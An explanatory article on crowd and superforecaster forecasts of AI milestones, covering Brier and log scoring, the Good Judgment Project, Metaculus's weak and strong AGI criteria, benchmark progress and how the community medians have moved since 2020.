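# Crowd and superforecaster forecasts of AI milestones: weak AGI, oracle AGI, superintelligence and strong AGI

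## Milestone questions, forecasters and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI milestones are numerical estimates of when AI systems will first reach a stated level of ability. Many come from volunteers on forecasting websites. Others come from panels recruited by researchers and from traders on prediction markets, where the price of a contract serves as a probability. The best-known set comes from Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' probabilities and publishes the result as a "community prediction".

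People forecast AI in steps because "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability, has no agreed definition. Two people who answer 2030 and 2050 may disagree about the pace of the technology, or they may have different machines in mind. Written resolution criteria, the conditions for settling a question, remove much of that ambiguity, but any one set of tests covers only part of what people mean by AGI. For example, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post on Metaculus's AI forecasts, described the tests in the platform's easiest AGI question as an easier problem than full human-level intelligence. A milestone ladder, a series of questions on successively stronger systems, produces a separate forecast for each one. It also shows whether someone expects the steps to come close together or decades apart, which a single date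 would hide.

Metaculus has four linked questions about AI milestones. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is about weak AGI, a single unified system that passes four tests a typical college-educated person could pass. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is about the time from weak AGI to an oracle AGI, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), the Metaculus user casens asked for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, an AI better than the best humans across the board. The fourth question is about the date of strong AGI, a system that passes harder tests, including robotic assembly and a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine. The oracle and superintelligence forecasts are conditional on weak AGI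 being created, because they measure time from that point.

### Reading a forecast of a date

A forecaster answers a "when" question by spreading 100% of the probability across possible dates. Suppose a question asks when humans will first land on Mars and allows dates up to the end of 2100. A forecaster might put 25% on a landing before 2034, 25% on 2034 to 2041, 25% on 2042 to 2059 and 15% on 2060 to 2100. The remaining 10% goes beyond the final allowed date and covers both a landing after 2100 and no landing at all.

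Her median is the start of 2042, meaning she thinks a landing before then is as likely as not. Her lower and upper quartiles are the start of 2034 and the start of 2060, so half of her probability lies between those dates. That range extends more than twice as far above the median as below it. Such forecasts often have this shape because an event cannot come earlier than today but can be delayed indefinitely. The final 10% also shows why forecasting sites report medians and not averages, since an outcome of "never" has no date to average.

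On 26 October 2026, Metaculus listed a median of 3 September 2027 for weak AGI, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The lower quartile had already passed, so the combined forecast implied a little over a 25% chance that a qualifying system had already appeared. For strong AGI, the median was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The median for superintelligence was 28.1 months after weak AGI, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months. The list did not include the oracle question, but an October 2025 copy of the page shows a median of 22.4 months, with quartiles of about 5 and 159 months.

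The probability that forecasters put beyond the last allowed value varies a good deal between questions, and medians don't show it. In August 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus weak AGI question put 2.3% after the year 2200. In March 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 14.6% on a gap of more than 360 months between weak AGI and oracle AGI, and 3.1% on a gap of less than 0.033 months, or about one day. On the superintelligence question by casens, forecasters had put 10.7% beyond 600 months, or fifty years, according to a copy from November 2024.

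### Why a scoring rule has to reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, and forecasters who want a good score will adapt to the rule. The most obvious rule is a penalty equal to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and states 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she states 100% instead, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. She therefore does better by exaggerating, and people who rely on her forecast will think the event is certain when she believes it is only 70% likely.

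Squaring the gap removes the incentive. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better. For a person who believes 70% and states *p*, the expected score is

0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)².

She cannot avoid the 0.21, which reflects her real uncertainty about the event. The squared term is the penalty for stating anything other than her belief, and it is zero only at *p* = 0.7.

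| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score for a person who believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Some researchers, including Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Their scale therefore runs from 0 to 2, and anyone comparing scores from different studies needs to check which version each study used.

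The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so 0 is perfect and more negative is worse. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 10% scores −2.3, one who gave it 1% scores −4.6, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity.

Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Calibration is only part of accuracy. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares two perfectly calibrated forecasters. One who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale, while one who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about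 0.13, because the second is far better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that a perfect record of predicting tomorrow's sunrise proves nothing, and concludes that one can only measure forecasters against each other.

Comparing forecasters reliably takes many questions. If events truly have a 70% chance, the formula above gives a forecaster who states 70% an expected Brier advantage of only 0.01 per question over one who states 60%. On any one question, the 60% forecaster does worse by 0.07 if the event happens and better by 0.13 if it does not. Because luck moves individual scores by much more than 0.01, it takes about 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error.

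### Where superforecasters come from

The word "superforecaster" goes back to forecasting tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed for the lowest Brier scores, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its volunteers assigned probabilities to more than 500 events, on subjects from pandemics to changes of national leadership, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

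At the end of each year the project picked out the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and put them in teams of their own. The first group of these superforecasters had 60 people, in five teams of twelve. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) compared their second-year scores with everyone else's on questions that stayed open for at least a month. For forecasts made in a question's first week, superforecasters averaged 0.25 on the 0-to-2 scale, members of ordinary teams with training in probability averaged 0.40, and untrained people who worked alone averaged 0.46. In the last week the averages were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. Superforecasters had a large lead in both weeks, but all three groups improved so much over time that untrained people working alone did about as well in the last week as superforecasters had in the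 first.

If luck had put people in the top 2%, most of them would have fallen back towards the average the next year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no sign of this. Kokotajlo, who reviewed the project's published results, reports some falling back, with about 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. On either account, skill explains much of the result. The effect of the label itself is less clear, because the selected forecasters also benefited from working with each other. A 2016 review of Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* on the blog Slate Star Codex also warned against treating superforecasters as a separate kind of person, because the project chose the 2% cut-off and the data show no sign of a natural break there.

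Their questions covered short periods, staying open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Kokotajlo adds that the organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer would fall between 10% and 90%, so the tournament provides little evidence about very rare events either. He also notes that the data do not directly show whether anyone can predict the events that matter for advanced AI. There is much less research on forecasts over years and decades, and it needs separate treatment.

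### Why averaging helps, and when it does not

The project also gained accuracy by aggregating forecasts. Suppose three people estimate how many months a company will need to release a product, and the true answer is 20. They guess 14, 24 and 28. Their errors are −6, +4 and +8, so they miss by 6 months on average. The mean of their guesses is 22, which misses by only 2 because the low guess partly offsets the high ones.

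If all three had relied on the same optimistic press release and guessed 10 months lower, their guesses would be 4, 14 and 18 months. The mean, 12, would miss by 8 months, the same as the average miss of the three guesses. Averaging would not reduce the error because all three guesses would be too low.

If forecasters' errors are independent and typically 10 months, the error of an average of *n* forecasts is typically 10/√*n* months, which is 5 months for four people and 1 month for a hundred. If each pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.3, the typical error for a hundred people is still about 5.5 months, and adding a million more would barely reduce it. A high forecaster count on an AI question is therefore weaker evidence than it looks if the forecasters read the same charts and company announcements, or look at the current median before they enter their own forecasts.

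However, isolation can also reduce accuracy. In the first year of the tournament, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the crowd's forecasts, or to discuss questions in teams. The teams were the most accurate, and the people who worked entirely alone were the least accurate. On those questions, the benefit of sharing news and criticism evidently outweighed the harm from any shared mistakes.

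The project also gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts when combining forecasts, and then usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit better statistical pooling with a 35% improvement over unweighted averaging. The push makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several people each arrive at 70% for separate reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than 70%. The method makes this adjustment by raising the odds to a power. For example, 70% corresponds to odds of 2.33 to 1, and an illustrative power of 2 raises them to 5.44 to 1, or about 84%. If the forecasters all have the same evidence, the push produces overconfidence. Metaculus uses its own rule to combine its users' forecasts.

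### Questions that take years to settle

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers got regular feedback because the organisers recalculated everyone's Brier score whenever a question closed. Mellers and colleagues cite earlier research finding that delayed or missing feedback restricts learning. The project paid participants who answered enough questions $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of their scores. The reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board, which came within months.

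Forecasters on the AGI questions may wait far longer for a score. The weak AGI question can stay open until 2200, and Metaculus has scheduled the oracle question to resolve in 2300. The questions resolve sooner if the systems arrive sooner, which makes the feedback uneven. Someone who expects weak AGI in 2028 will soon find out whether it arrived, but someone who correctly expects it in 2090 will probably not live to see their score. A strictly proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe only if they expect to see their score and care about it. Other forecasters lose little by copying the current median or leaving an outdated forecast in place for years.

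Waiting for the outcomes would not settle the matter either, because the four milestones can produce at most four, and an error about weak AGI is likely to come with errors about the rest. In the example above, separating a good forecaster from a slightly worse one took some 340 independent questions.

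## What each of the four milestones requires

On 18 January 2020, the Metaculus user Anthony opened the question that now defines weak AGI. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the word "weakly" was added later. Anthony wanted a definition close to established benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). He conceded that his criteria set an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate Metaculus question about machines matching human intelligence.

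### The four tests for weak AGI

Anthony meant each test to be easy for a college-educated person.

- The system must reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind that ended in 2019. Its silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a human in text alone, and nobody ever won it.
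- It must score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the WinoGrande collection. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can only interpret with everyday knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase.
- It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600 out of 800. The system sees only images of the exam pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers can train it on any other mathematics problems that are arguably distinct from SAT exams.
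- It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The player climbs through an underground pyramid looking for keys and treasure. Points are so rare that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no sign that it is on the right track.

The system must also be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the game. Anthony added that he wanted to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together for the test, not to add a test of introspection. A chatbot that hands the controls to a separate game-playing program would therefore fail. It is less clear whether a language model should pass if it writes and runs its own game-playing program, which was not a realistic possibility in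 January 2020.

### The harder tests for strong AGI

The strong AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened on 23 August 2020. A market of the same name on the trading site Manifold reproduces its criteria in full. Under these criteria, as before, there are four tests, and a single unified system must pass them all. At least some humans must be able to complete each test, which is a much higher level than "easily completable" by a typical graduate.

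- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The test is adversarial, so the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour humans and to try to unmask the machine. One success is enough, provided that Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.
- With suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent. One demonstration is again enough.
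- It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology, that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues published in 2020.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks from a group that Hendrycks also led. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts, and its code must pass every check for that problem.

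### How the questions resolve

Anthony's original text gives two ways to settle the weak AGI question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or a system's developers can state confidently and credibly that it would meet them. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

The strong AGI question can resolve by the same two routes or by a vote of the question's author and two experts, whichever comes first. The vote can settle the question even if nobody has run the tests and no developer has claimed success. On the original weak AGI question, the vote only settles disputes about a particular system.

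Both questions resolve to the day when the public first learned about the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement comes later. If a company describes a model in March 2027 and a vote in 2029 finds that it qualified, the question resolves to March 2027. Forecasters can therefore reasonably put some probability on past dates, as they were doing in October 2026 for weak AGI.

### Oracle AGI and superintelligence

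Matthew Barnett wrote the oracle question, which Metaculus opened on 5 May 2020. Archived copies from 2024 and 2025 include its title, author and forecasts, but not its resolution criteria. The general idea of an oracle comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the wiki entry *Oracle AI*, an oracle can answer questions but cannot act in the world. Researchers proposed oracles as a safety measure, since people could use a machine's knowledge without giving it any means of pursuing goals.

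The boundary is less clear than this suggests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, accepts that a system could in theory have superhuman ability without goals of its own. But it also argues that a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world is already a limited agent, because its text is a form of action. For example, if a chemist follows an oracle's instructions, the oracle's answers have consequences in the laboratory.

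The forecasts depend on whether an oracle must be limited to answering questions. If any system that can answer questions at a superhuman level counts, a superintelligence would also be an oracle, so the first oracle could not arrive after the first superintelligence. If the system must be unable to do anything else, developers might never build one, even long after building a superintelligence.

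The superintelligence question, which casens opened on Metaculus on 30 December 2021, has a much more concrete definition. The AI must be able to do any task that humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in that field. Examples include professional e-sports, physical sports, cooking, psychotherapy, original art, AI design and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. An AI that lacks some of these skills still qualifies if it can learn any given task in less than seven days, with internet access and as much computing power as other AIs of its time.

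The AI can also delegate, so an AI that designs one robot to play football and another to perform brain surgery would qualify, even if neither robot could do the other's job. This is more permissive than the "unified" rule for weak AGI, which requires the same system to handle everything.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of expert opinion, quotes Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence from his 2014 book, which requires that it "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Metaculus definition only requires the AI to equal the best humans, but it includes physical tasks and allows no exceptions. A system that made scientific discoveries far beyond any human could meet Bostrom's definition and still fail the Metaculus one if it could not produce a decent tennis player within a week.

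The counts for oracle AGI and superintelligence both start from weak AGI, so strong AGI is not a step on the way to either. An oracle does not need to handle physical objects, so it could arrive before any robot has assembled the model car that strong AGI requires.

### Where the weak AGI tests stand

The weak AGI question had not resolved by 26 October 2026, when Metaculus was still publishing a live forecast for it. Eight months earlier, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had argued that only the Atari game remained. He credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. These models were released over about five years, and his tally does not show that any single system has passed all three tests. The individual results also fit the written criteria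 less well than his tally implies.

The evidence on the Turing test comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge exchanged messages with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. The judges were students at the university or people recruited online. Jones and Bergen told some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person familiar with internet slang.

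| System | Share of games in which the judge chose the AI as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without the persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the persona | 21% |

A judge who could not tell the AI from the person would pick the AI as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 much more often than that when it had the persona, but only about a third of the time without it.

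Whether this satisfies the Metaculus test depends on the words "reliably" and "Loebner". The criteria don't set a pass rate for "reliably". If GPT-4.5 had an independent 73% chance of fooling each judge, it would fool a majority of a five-person panel about 87% of the time, but all five only about 21% of the time. Metaculus' administrators later interpreted the Loebner clause as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past contests had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots. Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary members of the public, and most of them made small talk. A strict reader could reasonably say that GPT-4.5 passed an easier test than the one in the question.

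Before those results, some people expected the conversation to be the last test AI would pass. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that it was the hardest of the four because it was the only adversarial one. The judges can change their approach when they notice a weakness.

Mollick's claim about the Winograd schemas is only partly right. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored between 88% and 90% on the original schemas, just below the 90% threshold. On WinoGrande, the harder collection named in the criteria, GPT-3 scored at most 77.7%, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. Google's ST-MoE had already scored 96.1% in 2022, but only after extra training on WinoGrande's own practice problems. Humans score about 94%. The threshold is clearly within reach of current methods, but the models Mollick named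 did not meet it on WinoGrande.

The designers of these schemas wanted problems that a program could not solve with statistics from large collections of text. But statistical methods did far better on the existing test set than anyone had expected, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*.

The SAT result is stronger. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives a score of 700 on the mathematics section, 100 points above the 2016 threshold. OpenAI supplied the questions as text, with images only where needed, while Metaculus requires images of the pages. Today's models can read photographs of printed pages, so this gap is small for them.

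The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data was potentially a much bigger obstacle. Companies train language models on much of the public web, which contains many more than ten SAT exams, so a literal reading would have excluded almost every capable model for a reason unrelated to its ability. Some later quotations of the criteria omit the limit, and Metaculus appears to have dropped it.

The remaining test is Montezuma's Revenge, with a limit of 100 hours of play, or about 21.6 million frames at 60 frames a second. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues encouraged a program to explore by giving it extra reward for reaching screens it could not yet predict. In some runs it found all 24 rooms. However, its standard training runs lasted nearly 2 billion frames, about ninety times the limit, and the program could do nothing except play the game.

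A language model has probably read guides to the game, which would give it an advantage over Burda's program. The criteria limit the hours of play but do not mention reading. Even a model that knows where the keys are has to time its jumps from the screen image, and Mollick did not credit any language model with the feat in his February 2026 tally. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against the milestone because of this game and the "unified" rule.

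No one has publicly reported putting a single system through all four tests. Because one system has to pass them all, the date depends on the last test to be passed, and progress on the other three now makes little difference. A weak AGI forecast that follows the criteria closely is now largely a forecast of when a general-purpose model will be able to explore 24 rooms of a 1984 video game and when someone will test whether it can.

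### Where the strong AGI tests stand

In February 2025, Alvin Ånestrand, who writes about AI forecasts, compared the AI systems of the time with the strong AGI criteria in *Forecasting AGI*. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were closest to passing the language and reasoning tests and were well behind on coding and robotics.

At least two models had already reached the 90% average on MMLU. In its January 2025 paper on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 90.8% for that model and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1. The criteria at the time also required at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects, so the averages alone would not have been enough. Ånestrand quoted the 75% rule in February 2025, but it is missing from the later copies of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* (26 February 2026) and *Metaculus AGI Question* (15 March 2026), which give only the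 90% average.

The edit made the test easier, and there was a good case for it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, including wrong answers in the official key. A system with perfect knowledge of virology could score below 75% on such questions. The paper estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions have errors, so even a perfect system could lose some of the 10 points that the 90% average allows.

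Recent models usually have no APPS score, because developers now mostly report results on newer coding benchmarks. When Hendrycks and colleagues published APPS in 2021, the best model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems under the strict rule. AI coding has improved greatly since then, and a current model may well be able to reach 90%.

The conversation and the model car are the harder half of the strong AGI question. Jones and Bergen's games lasted five minutes and used only text, while the strong AGI test lasts two hours, includes images and sound, and has judges who are told to try to identify the machine. To assemble the car, the system has to interpret printed instructions, handle small parts and notice its own mistakes over a long series of steps. The criteria accept an equivalent assembly task, but progress on written tests cannot substitute for it.

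### Passing the tests without being general

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous* that a system could meet the criteria without deserving the name AGI. Someone could give an existing model such as GPT-5 extra training on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The model would count as unified because the same network would handle all three, with no separate game-playing part. It could also describe what it was doing. But it would have gained no wider ability, and the commenter expects training on one task would probably make it worse at dissimilar ones.

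The argument works for those three tests, and the ST-MoE result on WinoGrande is an example of such training. It is much weaker for the Turing test, which the commenter's example leaves out, because well-informed judges can ask about anything and developers cannot prepare a model for a fixed list of problems. Anthony's text also says that the system should be applicable to many problems, which would give a panel some grounds for rejecting a model trained only for these tests.

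A more serious problem is that the tests leave out much of what people want from AGI, such as managing a project for several months or having a new scientific idea. Longterm Wiki's summary of Ånestrand's post similarly cautions that a system could pass and still lack the independence to replace human workers. The strong AGI question is also too strict in one respect, because the model car task would disqualify an AI that could do every office job but could not control a robot's fingers.

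In April 2026, traders on the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* estimated a 76% chance that the market's creator would not be comfortable calling the first qualifying system AGI. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence of what forecasters in general think.

### General systems that nobody tests

The opposite worry is that a generally capable system could exist for years before the question resolved, because its developers could ignore the criteria. Several of the tests are inconvenient or out of fashion. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, and a company has little commercial reason to have its system play a 1980s Atari game for 100 hours.

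The resolution rules provide some protection against dating a milestone too late. A credible statement from the developers is enough, and on the strong AGI question the committee can act without one. The official date is the day the public learned about the system, so a late judgement can still produce an early date. But somebody has to make that judgement, and they may need to test a model that its developer has already withdrawn. They could easily credit a newer model instead, making the official date too late.

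This kind of error would also affect the oracle and superintelligence questions. Suppose a system that could pass all four weak AGI tests appeared in January 2026, but nobody tested it and the official date became January 2028. If superintelligence then arrived in January 2030, the superintelligence question would resolve to 24 months. With prompt testing, it would have resolved to 48 months, even though the speed of AI progress was the same.

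For weak AGI, this second worry now seems more pressing. By Mollick's tally, only one test remains, and it is one of the tests developers have least reason to run.

Forecasters also may not be answering the question as written. Nobody knows how many of them have read the criteria, and some probably enter a date for their own idea of AGI. The "key factors" that Metaculus users list and vote on as possible influences on the date hint at this. In October 2025 the top factors for weak AGI included a war over Taiwan, the reliability of AI agents over more than 50 steps, delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, and a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna. None of them mentioned Montezuma's Revenge or any of the other tests. The factors in Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the strong AGI page were similar. They included regulation and investment but nothing about robots.

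These lists reflect the users who chose to vote, and a war over Taiwan could delay every test. Still, if forecasters were working closely from the criteria, the slowest tests would probably appear near the top of them.

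## How Metaculus turns individual forecasts into a date, and how the dates have moved

To forecast weak AGI on Metaculus, a user draws a curve over the range of possible dates. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability she gives to that period. One slider moves the peak and others change the shape. If she thinks the system will come either very soon or after a long delay, she can draw two humps and set the weight of each. Metaculus allows up to five humps, according to its general FAQ. Each is a logistic distribution, which looks like the normal bell curve with slightly fatter tails.

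The range can be open or closed at each end. A question about a party's share of the vote has closed ends at 0% and 100%, because no other result is possible. The weak AGI question's range runs from March 2020 to the start of 2200 and is open at both ends, so users can put probability outside it. They cannot say where outside it, so "2250" and "never" count as the same answer. On 18 July 2025, Metaculus showed a 0.1% probability before the range and 1.5% after it. The published median takes this probability into account.

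### How the platform combines the curves

Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast and ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest. The oldest has rank 1, and a forecast with rank *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*, where e is about 2.718. A forecast therefore loses weight when other people forecast after it, however many days have passed.

Suppose five users have forecast weak AGI. For simplicity, the table includes only the median of each user's curve.

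| User | Rank | Median | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 (oldest) | 2045 | 2.72 | 9.3% |
| Ben | 2 | 2032 | 4.11 | 14.1% |
| Chloe | 3 | 2035 | 5.65 | 19.3% |
| Dev | 4 | 2029 | 7.39 | 25.3% |
| Eva | 5 (newest) | 2028 | 9.36 | 32.0% |

Eva's forecast of 2028 is the earliest and has 32.0% of the weight. Adding the next earliest, Dev's 2029, brings the total to 57.3%, which passes 50%, so the recency-weighted median is 2029. With equal weights, the median would be 2032.

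Now suppose Ana changes her date from 2045 to 2040. Her forecast becomes the newest, with 32.0% of the weight, and everyone else drops a rank. The running total is now 25.3% at 2028, 44.6% at 2029 and 53.9% at 2032, so the combined median moves three years later, to 2032, even though Ana moved her own date five years earlier. The median would have moved by the same amount if she had pressed the button to reaffirm her 2045 forecast.

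Metaculus calls its result a median, but some users have described it as a weighted combination of forecasters' whole probability curves, which is closer to an average. The difference matters most for distant dates. If users with 10% of the weight put half their probability after 2100 and everyone else puts none there, an average gives 5% after 2100 and a median gives zero.

On popular questions, the weighting makes the published date mostly reflect the few dozen people who forecast or updated most recently. Metaculus says that on a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √*N* of them need to forecast or update to change the result substantially, which is about 42 people for the weak AGI question. If all of its roughly 1,800 forecasts were still active, the formula would give half of the total weight to the newest 57. A forecast halfway between the oldest and newest in the ordering would have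 about 1/250,000 of the weight of the newest one.

Those forecasters can also see the community prediction. Metaculus hides it when a question opens, so that the first forecasts do not influence later ones too much. On the weak AGI question, it appears to have been hidden for two days in January 2020, judging by the dates on the page.

The community prediction's weights don't account for forecasters' track records. Metaculus also calculated a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good records, until retiring it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the community prediction 0.108, so leaving out track records evidently reduced accuracy only slightly on those questions.

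### What a forecaster can earn

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two main scores, both based on the logarithmic score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with a flat distribution, which gives every outcome the same chance. The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, and all participants' Peer scores add up to zero.

Users receive their scores when a question resolves, but the scores cover the whole time it was open, so an early forecast earns or loses points for as long as it stands. In one of Metaculus' examples, a yes-or-no question is open for five days and resolves "yes". A user makes no forecast on the first day and scores 0. She says 40% on the second day (−32) and 70% on the third (+49), keeps that forecast on the fourth (+49) and says 80% on the fifth (+68). Her final score is the average of the five days, +27.

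If a question resolves before its scheduled closing date, every remaining day gets a score of zero. Some questions, such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. Without the zeros, users could gain on these questions by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later.

On the weak AGI question, the same rule makes the rewards very small. The question opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. If it resolves on 3 September 2027, the median forecast in October 2026, 4.2% of its scheduled duration will have passed. The best possible Baseline score on a date question is +183, so a user with the best possible forecast from the first day would finish with about 8 points. Someone who joined on 26 October 2026 with an equally good forecast would earn less than 1 point, and the worst possible forecast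 over the same period would lose about 1 point. The average score on Metaculus' date and number questions is +13. Users therefore have almost no scoring incentive to update a weak AGI forecast this month.

### The forecasts since 2020

The earliest figures come from The Decoder's article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Most of the others come from archived copies of Metaculus pages. Some copies have no reliable date, but their forecaster counts show roughly when they were made. A dash means the source gives no figure.

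**Weak AGI**

| Source and date | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, early 2020 | 2050 | – | about 20 |
| The Decoder, about spring 2022 | Oct 2042 | – | – |
| The Decoder, about spring 2023 | Jan 2026 | – | 747 |
| Metaculus, before July 2025 | 12 Nov 2027 | 12 Dec 2025 to 22 Jun 2032 | 1,516 |
| Metaculus, before July 2025 | 21 Oct 2027 | 25 Dec 2025 to 30 Mar 2032 | 1,523 |
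| Metaculus, 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 Dec 2025 to 9 May 2030 | 1,663 |
| Metaculus, 31 Aug 2025 | 19 Apr 2027 | 9 Jan 2026 to 5 Jun 2030 | 1,674 |
| Metaculus, 28 Oct 2025 | 27 Sep 2027 | 9 Apr 2026 to May 2031 | about 1,700 |
| Metaculus, 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | – | about 1,700 |
| Metaculus, 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 | 11 Nov 2026 to Mar 2032 | about 1,700 |
| Metaculus, 26 Jul 2026 | 23 Aug 2028 | – | about 1,800 |
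| Metaculus, 26 Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 | 23 Sep 2026 to 1 Nov 2029 | about 1,800 |

**Strong AGI**

| Source and date | Median | Quartiles | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, about spring 2022 | mid-2057 | – | – |
| The Decoder, about spring 2023 | Oct 2031 | – | – |
| Metaculus, before late Feb 2025 | 29 Nov 2031 | 2 Jun 2027 to 23 Apr 2042 | 1,421 |
| Metaculus, 22 Feb 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 | 10 Oct 2026 to 18 Apr 2038 | 1,499 |
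| Metaculus, 9 Aug 2025 | Jul 2032 | 28 Nov 2027 to Dec 2041 | 1,741 |
| Metaculus, 30 Oct 2025 | Jun 2033 | 13 Oct 2028 to Jun 2045 | about 1,800 |
| Longterm Wiki, 15 Mar 2026 | Sep 2032 | – | about 1,800 |
| Metaculus, 20 Jun 2026 | Feb 2033 | 20 Mar 2029 to Jun 2041 | about 1,900 |
| Metaculus, 26 Jul 2026 | Oct 2032 | – | about 1,900 |
| Metaculus, 26 Oct 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 | 26 Mar 2028 to Oct 2036 | about 1,900 |

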